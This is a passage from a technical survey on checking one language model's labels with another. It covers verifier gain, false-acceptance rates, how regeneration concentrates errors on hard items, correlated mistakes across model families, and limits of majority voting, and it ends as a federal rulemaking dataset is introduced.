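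Whether the check happens in a new conversation seems to matter less. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which a model looked for known errors in 30 pieces of work, either in a fresh session or in the conversation that had produced the work. F1 was 28.6% in the fresh sessions and 27.1% in the original conversations, and the difference was not significant. In a related experiment, a second round of checking by the same model increased false alarms by 62%.

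### When the verifier is simply the better model

Cross-verification also needs to be compared with the stronger model working alone. Ahtisham and colleagues subtract the generator's own kappa from the kappa after checking, so a verifier gets credit for any label that it would have got right without help. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) compared the result of checking with what the better of the two models achieves alone. They formed 48 pairs from twelve open models and had each model in a pair review the other's answers to questions that a program could grade. When Qwen3-8B reviewed the weaker Llama-3.1-8B's answers to mathematics problems, accuracy rose 33.2 percentage points above Llama's own but remained 6.4 points below what Qwen achieved alone.

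Checking beat the stronger model in only 9 of the 96 directions, mainly because reviewers tended to follow the answer they read. For example, one task was to count the numbers below 1,000 with exactly three divisors, which are the squares of the primes up to 31. Llama left 31 off its list of primes and answered 10 instead of 11. Qwen had answered 11 on its own, but after reading Llama's solution it wrote down the correct limit, copied the incomplete list and answered 10.

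On questions that only the reviewer could solve alone, the final answer was right 40% of the time when the reviewer was the stronger model and 17% when it was the weaker one. A stronger reviewer raised accuracy above the generator's in 42 of 48 cases, while a weaker reviewer significantly lowered it in 22 of 48.

In the tutoring study, Gemini improved Claude's labels in categories such as probing, where Gemini was already slightly better than the other models. The improvement may therefore have come from Gemini's own labelling ability rather than from checking Claude's work. A way to test this would be to have Gemini label the same utterances alone, using the same second prompt. If it did as well, Claude's first pass would have added cost without improving the labels.

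A second model can still be worth paying for if it answers without seeing the first model's work. Zhang and Shrestha had the two models in each pair answer independently, then trained a small program to choose between the answers using signals such as each model's confidence. The chosen answers were 1.2 points more accurate on average than the stronger model's own. When one model reviewed the other's answer instead, accuracy was 3.0 points below the stronger model's own if the stronger model was the reviewer, and 1.6 points below if the weaker one was. Reviewing also cost more than choosing in every pair.

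## Thirty-seven models as checkers, and what regeneration does to errors

Lu and colleagues compared self-verification with cross-verification on a far larger scale than the tutoring study, using questions whose answers a program can mark. They tested 37 open models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. Six are published question sets on mathematics, common sense, science and other academic subjects. The other three, which they generated themselves, are Sudoku grids with twelve empty cells, products of two small matrices, and 3SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

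Each model first answered questions as a generator. It then acted as a verifier, which meant reading a question and an answer, reasoning about them, and marking the answer correct or incorrect. Most of the comparisons use the 21 models that had post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason at length.

Lu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cross-verification. In same-family verification, the verifier checks a model of another size from its own family, as when a large Llama 3 model checks a small one. In cross-family verification, it checks a model from a different family. However, the four DeepSeek models in the test are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model, so some cross-family pairs share an origin. This probably makes the differences between the settings look smaller than they are.

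### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues' main measure is verifier gain, the precision of the accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so in the usual symbols

gain = sθ / (sθ + f(1 − θ)) − θ = θ(1 − θ)(s − f) / (sθ + f(1 − θ)).

The second form makes it easier to see that the gain is positive only if the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones (s > f), and that its size depends heavily on the generator's accuracy. A verifier with s = 0.95 and f = 0.40 adds 5.5 percentage points to a generator that is right 90% of the time, but 20.4 points to one that is right half the time.

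Cross-family verification produced the largest gains, followed by same-family verification and then self-verification. Self-verification produced almost no gain for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families in the test, but some gain for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

This pattern is partly arithmetic. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points by checking its own answers, and this limit falls as models improve. When the same model checks other families, many of the generators are weaker, so the possible gain is larger. As in the tutoring study, some of the gain may also come from verifiers strong enough to answer the questions themselves.

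Gains also depended on the task, and were largest for mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT and smaller for factual questions and matrix products. Checking a completed Sudoku takes much less work than filling one in, but checking a fact takes roughly the same knowledge as generating it. Most labelling is probably closer to the factual questions, since a verifier has to read the item and apply the same definitions as the labeller. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* even found that models were often less accurate at judging answers than at solving the same tasks, including multiple-choice questions and programming.

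### Why strong models accept answers like their own

Among the 21 post-trained models, the false-acceptance rate f rose with the verifier's own accuracy when it checked its own solutions or those of its family, but fell slightly when it checked other families' solutions. The arithmetic of verifier gain does not explain this difference. To find out why, Lu and colleagues embedded the written solutions of twelve of the smaller models and measured how similar each pair's solutions were. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Across the 108 cross-family pairs, greater similarity also went with a lower verifier gain.

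Lu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards familiar reasoning. A verifier that reasons the same way as the generator will often make the same mistake, reach the same answer and count the match as confirmation. Post-training seems to strengthen the effect. In both Qwen families, it raised f and lowered the gain in self-verification, even though the models had become better at answering questions. It raised the gain in cross-family verification.

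The strong models may also have already checked their own answers and corrected the easier mistakes, which would leave less for a separate check to find. Lu and colleagues searched the generators' answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Question difficulty is another possible explanation, which the similarity analysis does not rule out. A strong model's wrong answers are mostly on questions it finds hard, so when it verifies its own answers, the errors it has to catch are mostly on those questions. When it checks a weaker model, many of the wrong answers are on questions it can solve. Comparing similar and dissimilar verifiers of equal ability on the same wrong answers would help separate bias from difficulty.

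### How lenient verifiers are

Model verifiers generally err by accepting too much. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. Iyengar found that eight model judges together accepted 51% of the wrong answers and 93% of the correct ones on the same problems. So f can differ widely even on one benchmark.

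*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports an even stronger tendency to accept answers in models that checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times as high for wrong answers as for correct ones. At that ratio, a verifier that rejects 5% of correct answers would accept about 75% of wrong ones.

Some verifiers err towards rejection instead. Gupta and Joshi also cite a specialised mathematics model that accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers in its test but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. The wrong answers were artificial, which may have made them easier to spot. Programs that compare an answer with a key also usually err towards rejection, mostly because of differences in format. One such program rejected 10.4% of correct answers to MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones.

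Better generators can make a verifier less useful. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, the share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the generator got stronger, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Suppose a team replaces a generator that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time, and f rises by that much while s stays at 0.95. The share of wrong labels after filtering would rise from 7.8% to 8.8%, even though the new generator makes half as many mistakes. Teams therefore need to measure f again whenever they change the generator.

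### Why the tutoring study came out the other way

In the tutoring study, models improved their own labels more than they improved one another's. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' result, partly because the studies measured different things. Ahtisham and colleagues let the verifier replace a label and scored every final label, so changing a correct label to a wrong one lowered the result. Lu and colleagues' verifiers could only accept or reject answers. A verifier that rejects many correct answers along with nearly all the wrong ones has a high verifier gain, but it would have lowered the result considerably in the tutoring study.

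The tasks and models also differed. Labels for a tutor's intent can't be checked against an answer key, and a second reading of the codebook may explain part of the gain from self-verification. The tutoring study used three commercial models that initially performed at similar levels, while Lu and colleagues' cross-family averages include many pairs in which a strong model checked a weak one.

Lu and colleagues took their reference answers from answer keys and the rules of the puzzles. The tutoring study's reference labels came partly from Gemini, which could have affected some comparisons more than others. Lu and colleagues' test is the better guide to choosing a verifier when answers have a definite key. Neither study shows which verifier to choose for codebook labels, so a team would do better to measure s and f on its own data. Ahtisham and colleagues could calculate both rates from their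 existing logs, which include the initial label, the verifier's decision and the final label for every utterance.

### What regeneration does when all items are equally hard

Verifier gain is meant to predict the improvement from sending rejected answers back to the generator. Lu and colleagues tested this with twelve models, using each as both generator and verifier, for a total of 144 pairs. For each question, the generator made up to ten attempts, stopping when the verifier accepted an answer. If the verifier rejected all ten, the pipeline kept the last one. The measured improvement correlated with the predicted gain, and more strongly after ten attempts than after three.

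To see what regeneration does to errors, suppose first that the generator has the same chance θ of labelling any item correctly, on every attempt. The verifier accepts an attempt with probability

a = sθ + f(1 − θ).

For the first accepted label to come on attempt k and be correct, the verifier must reject k − 1 attempts and then accept a correct one. This has probability (1 − a)^(k−1) · sθ. Adding this up over all k gives

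sθ · (1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …) = sθ / a,

which is the precision of a single round of filtering. A rejection changes nothing about the next attempt, so labels accepted on the fifth attempt are as reliable as those accepted on the first.

In the earlier dataset of 10,000 items (θ = 0.90, s = 0.95 and f = 0.40), filtering left 400 wrong labels and 1,050 items without a label. Unlimited regeneration gives every item a label, of which about 447 are wrong. The error rate among labeled items is 4.5% in both cases, because the 1,050 additional labels are wrong at the same rate as the others.

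### What changes when some items are harder

Real items are rarely equally hard. In Iyengar's example, a small Llama model solved the average problem in a mathematics benchmark on 27% of its attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard, the model would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten attempts at each. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

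Now suppose the generator always labels 8,000 of the 10,000 items correctly and labels the other 2,000, the difficult ones, correctly half the time. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, and filtering still accepts 8,550 correct labels and 400 wrong ones. But all the wrong labels are on difficult items, and 650 of the 1,050 rejected items are difficult ones.

With unlimited regeneration, all 8,000 easy items end up with correct labels. For a difficult item, an attempt is correct and accepted with probability 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, and wrong and accepted with probability 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. So 0.20 / (0.475 + 0.20) = 29.6% of difficult items, or about 593, end up with wrong labels. Regeneration raises the error rate from 4.5% to 5.9%.

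In the worst case, the generator always labels 9,000 items correctly and always gets the same 1,000 wrong. Filtering removes 600 of the 1,000 errors. Each time the generator relabels one of those 600 items, it produces another wrong label, which the verifier has a 40% chance of accepting. With no limit on attempts, the verifier eventually accepts a wrong label for all 600, and the dataset has as many errors as if nobody had checked it. With a stricter verifier (f = 0.05), each of the 1,000 items would need 20 attempts on average, but all of them would still end up wrong.

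The table gives the number of wrong labels in each case, with the error rate among accepted labels in brackets. The middle column is for a pipeline that discards an item after three rejections.

| The generator's accuracy | Filtering only | Up to three attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every item | 400 (4.5%) | 446 (4.5%) | 447 (4.5%) |
| 100% on 8,000 items, 50% on 2,000 | 400 (4.5%) | 572 (5.8%) | 593 (5.9%) |
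| 100% on 9,000 items, 0% on 1,000 | 400 (4.5%) | 784 (8.0%) | 1,000 (10.0%) |

After the first round, the three cases have the same θ, s, f, precision and verifier gain, so a team cannot use any of these figures to determine which row its own dataset resembles.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had found this effect in computer programs. Models wrote up to 200 solutions to each task in HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, and the benchmark's own tests served as the verifier. A larger set of tests then showed which accepted programs worked. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained no decimals.

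The more attempts it took to get a program that passed, the more likely that program was to be wrong. This surprised Stroebl and colleagues at first, because each attempt is independent of the last. It happened because the models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the later attempts were nearly all on hard tasks.

They modeled this with two kinds of task, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and the generator solves them on 87% of attempts, compared with 13% for hard tasks. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. After one rejection, the probability that a task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and after two it reaches 97%. These values imply that 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, rising to 42% on the second and 58% on the third.

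Stroebl and colleagues also weighed the harm of a wrong program against the benefit of a correct one. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. When the harm was greater still, it could be best not to use the model at all. They warned that the same problem affects datasets that researchers build by resampling until a verifier accepts an answer.

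### Does accuracy converge to precision?

Lu and colleagues write that, with unlimited resampling, the accuracy of the accepted answers converges to the verifier's precision, as long as the generator has some chance of producing a correct answer. They calculate precision over a whole dataset. The claim is right for a single item or for items that are all equally hard, but generally not for a dataset whose items differ in difficulty. The case with 2,000 difficult items meets their condition, since the generator can label every item correctly, but accuracy converges to 94.1%, below the pooled precision of 95.5%.

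The two figures weight the items differently. Pooled precision is an average in which each item counts in proportion to its chance of acceptance, so easy items count for more. Under unlimited regeneration, every item gets exactly one label and counts equally. Write aᵢ for the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt on item i, and qᵢ for the precision on that item. Then

pooled precision − accuracy with unlimited regeneration = Cov(aᵢ, qᵢ) / mean(aᵢ),

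where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if items with a high chance of acceptance also tend to have high precision. That will usually be the case, because both rise with the generator's accuracy on the item. If s and f are the same for all items and s is greater than f, the final accuracy always lies between θ and the pooled precision. It reaches the pooled precision only when all items are equally hard, and falls to θ when the generator either always or never gets an item right.

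If s and f vary between items, the gap can be larger or smaller. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% on the easiest quarter. With s = 0.51 on the 2,000 hard items, unlimited regeneration would leave about 880 wrong labels instead of 593. But Iyengar found that a model checking software fixes was more lenient on easy problems. Greater strictness on hard items would leave fewer wrong labels if it lowered f more than s. If the verifier were strict enough on those items, precision after regeneration could even exceed the pooled precision.

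Lu and colleagues' test of 144 pairs does not contradict this. A correlation shows that pairs with a higher predicted gain tended to have a higher measured gain, but it would be just as strong if every measured gain were a third lower than predicted. Verifier gain is still a reasonable way to rank pairs, but forecasts based on it will usually underestimate the error rate in a regenerated dataset.

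Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, are more careful about the scope of the result. They prove that accuracy after resampling converges to precision for one fixed question, and note that their theory does not formally cover whole datasets. They also analyze pipelines in which the verifier gives a score and anything above a threshold is accepted. Raising the threshold lowers both s and f, and the ROC curve plots s against f for every threshold. For a given question, accuracy after resampling depends only on this curve and the generator's accuracy.

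How much a verifier improves label accuracy at a strict threshold depends on its ratio s/f there, which its performance at a lenient threshold does not reveal. Suppose two verifiers perform equally well at a lenient threshold. At a strict one, both accept 30% of correct labels, but the first accepts 1% of wrong labels and the second 10%. If the generator is right 90% of the time, the first verifier's accepted labels would be 99.6% correct and the second's 96.4%. Both would need just under four attempts per item. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Dorner and colleagues found that two verifiers of different sizes gave the same accuracy when the generator made few attempts, but their accuracy diverged as the number of attempts grew. A pilot with a lenient threshold and few retries is therefore a poor basis for choosing a verifier for a stricter pipeline.

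### When the verdicts are not independent

All these calculations assume that the verdicts on repeated attempts at an item are independent, given whether each label is correct. This is plausible for long answers such as programs, if the attempts differ. It is less plausible for labels, because with only a handful of categories the generator will often return the label that the verifier has just rejected, and a consistent verifier will reject it again.

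At the other extreme, the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same label for the same item. In the worst case above, it would accept 400 of the 1,000 wrong labels on the first attempt. If the generator kept repeating the other 600, the verifier would reject them every time, so regeneration would add no errors but also no labels.

Suppose each of the 2,000 difficult items has one correct label and one tempting wrong one, and the verifier has a separate, fixed verdict on each. Unlimited regeneration would then leave 420 wrong labels instead of 593, and 460 items would never get a label. Most real verifiers probably fall between these extremes, since the same model can give different verdicts when asked twice. Running the verifier several times on the same few hundred labels would show how much its verdicts vary.

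Independence also fails if the generator receives the verifier's reasons for a rejection. Good feedback can make the next attempt more accurate, but feedback on a wrongly rejected label steers the generator away from the right answer. The higher pass rate in Salesforce's customer-service pipeline does not show which happened. If every task had the same 28% chance of passing on each attempt, 73% would have passed within four attempts without any feedback, slightly more than the 70% that passed with it.

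### Limiting and recording attempts

Capping the number of attempts reduces the number of wrong labels but leaves some items unlabeled. An item receives a correct accepted label within K attempts with probability (sp/a)(1 − (1 − a)^K), where p is the generator's accuracy on that item, s and f are the checker's acceptance rates for correct and wrong labels, and a = sp + f(1 − p) is the probability that an attempt is accepted. With a cap of three, the pipeline discards 12 items if all are equally hard, 70 if 2,000 are difficult, and 217 if the generator always fails on 1,000. In the last case, 216 of the 217 would have received wrong labels without the cap.

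How a pipeline handles items that reach the cap matters as much as the cap itself. Lu and colleagues kept the last answer even though the verifier had rejected it. In the 10,000-item example, only 43% of the labels that the verifier rejects in the first round are correct, and when items differ in difficulty, that share falls with each further round. Keeping such labels gives full coverage but adds the least reliable ones. Dorner and colleagues allowed up to 25 attempts and counted a question as wrong if the verifier accepted none of them. A labelling pipeline can instead leave the item blank or pass it to a person.

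Logging how many attempts each item needed takes almost no effort and can show which case applies. For each attempt, the next table shows the share of labels that the verifier accepts and, after the semicolon, the share of those accepted labels that are wrong.

| Attempt | 90% on every item | 50% on 2,000 items | 0% on 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 89.5%; 4.5% | 89.5%; 4.5% | 89.5%; 4.5% |
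| Second | 89.5%; 4.5% | 78.0%; 15.9% | 63.6%; 36.0% |
| Third | 89.5%; 4.5% | 69.9%; 26.1% | 43.2%; 87.1% |

The acceptance rates can be calculated from the log without human labels. If they stay level, regeneration is probably harmless. If they fall, either the items differ in difficulty or the verifier keeps rejecting the same correct labels, and reading some of the items that needed a second or third attempt can show which. Without the log, those items can't be identified in the finished dataset. In the case with 2,000 difficult items and a cap of three, they make up about 10% of the accepted labels but contain 30% of the errors.

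*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. Each failure is evidence that the next attempt will fail too, so extra attempts help most on problems of medium difficulty and very little on those the generator almost never solves. On the hardest set, the share of problems solved rose from 14% to 27% when pass rates from a related model's earlier runs were used to choose which problems to retry.

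That improvement almost vanished when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers. If a generator labels an item correctly on 2% of its attempts, even a verifier that accepts every correct label and 5% of wrong ones will accept more than two wrong labels for each correct one. On such items, an extra attempt is more likely to add an error than a correct label, so stopping early gives better results.

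## Models that make the same mistakes

A second model can catch a wrong label only if it does not make the same mistake as the first. A common precaution is to use a verifier from another company, and cross-family verification gave the largest gains in Lu and colleagues' tests. But models from different companies still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap across more than 350 models.

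Kim and colleagues used three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards, which record many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. The one from the company Hugging Face has 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the one from Stanford, called Helm, has 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings, and rated 450 of the pairings by hand.

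### Counting shared errors

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at the questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. A Helm question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which puts the chance rate at 12.7%. On average, the models matched 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. One model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

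On Hugging Face, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they had the same developer or the same base architecture, by about 7 percentage points for each. More accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often. Kim and colleagues' estimates for Helm imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong, and that two models each one standard deviation above average do so on 74%. Having the same developer adds only 2 points on Helm. A team that upgrades both its generator and its verifier to more accurate models may therefore end up with a less independent check.

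The chance rate of one third assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true. If a question has one plausible wrong option and two silly ones, even unrelated models will often choose the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline. They had 38 models answer ten benchmarks five times each, including GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, out of all comparisons in which at least one was wrong. For the baseline, they calculated the expected rate from the two models' error rates and from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers matched on the same question.

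Overlap still exceeded this baseline. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average excess ranged from about 0.09 to 0.17 across groups of pairs. This is a much smaller effect than 60% against 33%, which suggests that tempting wrong options explain a good part of the matching. For a labelling pipeline, though, the raw rate is what matters, because a wrong label gets through when both models choose it, whether they share a quirk or the item would have misled almost anyone.

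### Letting models vote

Some pipelines ask many models and keep the most common answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models on 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

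The 87% may not be comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%, because Manrique and colleagues do not specify whether it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option or the share of pairs of failing models that chose the same one. If three of four failing models choose one wrong option and the fourth chooses another, the first measure is 75% and the second is 50%.

The majority vote is clearer evidence that the models share mistakes. The 15 models averaged 75% accuracy, and if their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, but this goes too far, because the vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and a team without reference labels would not know which model was best.

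They also point out that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and conclude that the group knows the answers. But with 15 random guessers, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), there were almost no GPQA questions that every model failed when the questions had multiple-choice options. Without the options, all 18 models failed the same 10 of the 79 questions (12.7%). Labelling tasks that ask for free text, such as extracting a diagnosis from a medical note, may have more items that every model gets wrong than tasks with a short list of categories.

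Shared errors also limit what averaging numerical estimates can achieve. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 small and medium-sized open models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, and each model answered each question about 350 times. About 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors came from errors shared by all its answers to a question, so averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7%. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of one model, but did no better than a team of copies of the best of the five.

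### Why agreement is weak evidence of accuracy

Suppose two models each label 10,000 items as yes or no, and each is wrong on 10% of them. The pipeline keeps only the labels they agree on. The table compares the case where their errors are independent with one where both models are wrong on the same 6% of items.

| | Independent errors | Both wrong on 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,100 | 8,600 |
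| Only the first model wrong | 900 | 400 |
| Only the second model wrong | 900 | 400 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 600 |
| Labels kept | 8,200 | 9,200 |
| Share of kept labels that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

Agreement rises from 82% to 92%, and the kept labels get worse. In general, if each model is wrong on a share e of the items and both are wrong on a share c, then

agreement = 1 − 2e + 2c, and the error rate among kept labels = c / (1 − 2e + 2c).

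If each model's error rate stays fixed, every additional shared error raises agreement. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of items agree on 80% if they never err on the same item, and every label they agree on is right. If they make identical errors, they agree on everything, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The level of agreement doesn't reveal the error rate. Two models with 10% error rates that make the same error on 6% of items agree on 92%, and about 6.5% of those labels are wrong. Two models that are each wrong on 4% of items, never the same ones, also agree on 92%, and all of those labels are right.

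As a verifier, the second model accepts a label when its own label matches. Its false-acceptance rate f is the share of the first model's errors that it repeats, which is 10% in the first case and 60% in the second. With more than two categories, two models can both be wrong but choose different labels. If both are wrong on 6% of items and match on 60% of those, 3.6% of all items get the same wrong label from both models, and 4.0% of the kept labels are wrong. Kim and colleagues' measure gives only the match rate, here 60%, so a team also needs to know how often both models are wrong.

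On some tasks, current models' errors overlap about as much as in the second column of the table. That column's numbers correspond to an error correlation of 0.56, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that they fall on exactly the same items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same average correlation in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* when GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

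*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task closer to ordinary labelling. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their labels with the majority label of 100 people. On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, 9.1% of their labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so an ordinary sample would probably give a lower error rate. Labels were still more reliable when all the models agreed, since the models' majority label was wrong on 37% of the items where they disagreed.

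Models can also come to agree without becoming more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič formed teams of five copies of one model and let each copy read its teammates' estimates and revise its own twice. The typical spread of estimates within a team fell by 93%, but the team's error fell by less than 1%.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these measures treat the reference label as correct. If the reference is wrong and two models are right, the models appear to have made the same mistake. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve models in the study missed. One refers to a figure missing from the dataset. In another, a typo has corrupted the option marked correct. In a third, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the marked answer is to check the pulse. No clinician determined whether the models or the answer key were right, so the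 study recommends these questions for review and does not call them errors.

This problem is greater for more accurate models. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 2% of the questions. If the models are wrong on 20%, faulty keys account for a small part of their apparent errors. If the models are wrong on 2%, faulty keys account for about half, and the models will give the same answer on nearly all of those questions. Faulty keys could therefore explain part of why Kim and colleagues found that errors overlap more among more accurate models.

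The résumé ratings have a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and found that the differences correlated at about 0.65 between models. But an odd human rating shifts both models' differences in the same direction. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models' and all the errors were independent, the correlation would still be 0.5. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that three older models' errors on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.77, but a surprising event also makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

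Fortuna and Bertalanič checked how much of their result came from errors in the answer key. They flagged 29 of the 529 questions because the models' estimates were close together but at least 1.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 30) from the recorded answer. The models were right on all four flagged questions whose answers could be looked up, and most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the models' typical shared error by only about 5%, so faulty keys were not its main cause. The check would miss smaller mistakes in the key and any mistakes on questions where the models disagreed.

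When models agree with each other but not with the answer key, their agreement cannot show whether they or the key are wrong. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models answered 1,500 questions about images. On 8.9% of the questions, all the models that gave a usable answer chose the same option, which differed from the key. When two models were both wrong according to the key, they picked the same option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after the researchers shuffled the questions to break any link between the models' answers. Some of those matches will be due to faulty keys and others to real shared errors, and only rechecking the questions can distinguish them.

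### What a second model can still add

A second model removes some errors even when its mistakes overlap heavily with the first model's. In the example where both models are wrong on 6% of items, keeping only the labels they agree on lowers the error rate from 10% to 6.5% and sets aside 800 items. A person who relabelled those 800 items correctly would fix 400 of the first model's errors, compared with about 80 if the 800 items were chosen at random.

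The overlap between models' errors can also be small. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 GPQA questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. One of the six errors came from a shared convention about units. All four models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, but the key gave the same quantity as 11.44 kilojoules per gram. Codebook labeling leaves more room for such errors than mathematics does, because models may all apply the everyday meaning of a category that the codebook defines more narrowly.

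A common way to summarise overlap is the effective number of votes. For n models with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes, and the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. *SynthAVE* (2026), a pipeline for labelling products in online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt. Their average correlation was 0.36, which gives 2.6 effective votes, but this panel beat every one of its members. The effective number measures how much independent evidence a panel contains, but whether voting beats the best judge also depends on how much better that judge is than the others.

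### Choosing a verifier by its errors

A team that wants to choose a verifier by error overlap needs reference labels for its own kind of item, made without help from any candidate model. Checking only the disagreements would miss shared errors, as in the tutoring study. The sample also has to contain enough of the generator's errors. Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilized after about 200 items, but those judges were wrong on roughly a third of them. If a generator is wrong on 10% of items, the team would need about 650 labelled items to get as many errors. A sample of 200 would contain only about 20 errors, and if a candidate repeated 12 of them, the true rate at which it repeats the generator's errors could be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

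Low overlap in errors is not enough to make a verifier useful. One that tosses a coin accepts only half of the wrong labels, fewer than the 60% in the example, but it leaves the error rate at 10% because it also accepts only half of the correct ones (s = f). Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of just 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, but combining the two kinds gave mixed results. On one dataset, a mixed panel of eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On another, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A team should therefore compare candidates on the error rate and coverage they produce. It should also test them in the role they will have, since reviewers tend to follow the answer they read.

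Knowing which company made each model is a poor substitute for this measurement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most strongly correlated pair among Kohli's judges. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9. In Manrique and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Tieman and Markou offer a way to compare models without reference labels. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together, after adjusting for how often each character appeared. Models whose answers shared fewer patterns also tended to share fewer errors on the benchmarks. The excess overlap in errors was 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar. The relationship was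 weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. They did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more accurate. The method could help a team narrow a long list of candidates before paying people to label a sample.

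## A rulemaking dataset: what a spot-check of about 100 labels can show

Language models make some of the same mistakes, so a wrong label can pass every automatic check. The last evidence about a dataset's accuracy therefore often comes from people who read a small sample of it. DOCKET, a dataset about US federal regulation, is useful for working out how much such a sample can show, because its makers published the result for each labelling step they checked.

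When a US agency wants to change a regulation, it usually publishes a proposal, invites public comment, and responds to the significant comments when it issues the final rule. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments, along with 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones. They used the data to test whether language models raise the same points as real commenters, and found that most of the models agreed least with labour unions.

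Models produced all the labels. GPT-5-mini split the rules into about 676,000 provisions, such as a single deadline or prohibition, and Llama 3.3 70B split the comments into 13.6 million claims. A search program and a small trained model picked out pairs of claims and provisions that might belong together. GPT-5-mini then decided whether each pair did, which produced about a million links. Models also labelled the type of commenter, the main concern of each comment and the agency's response.

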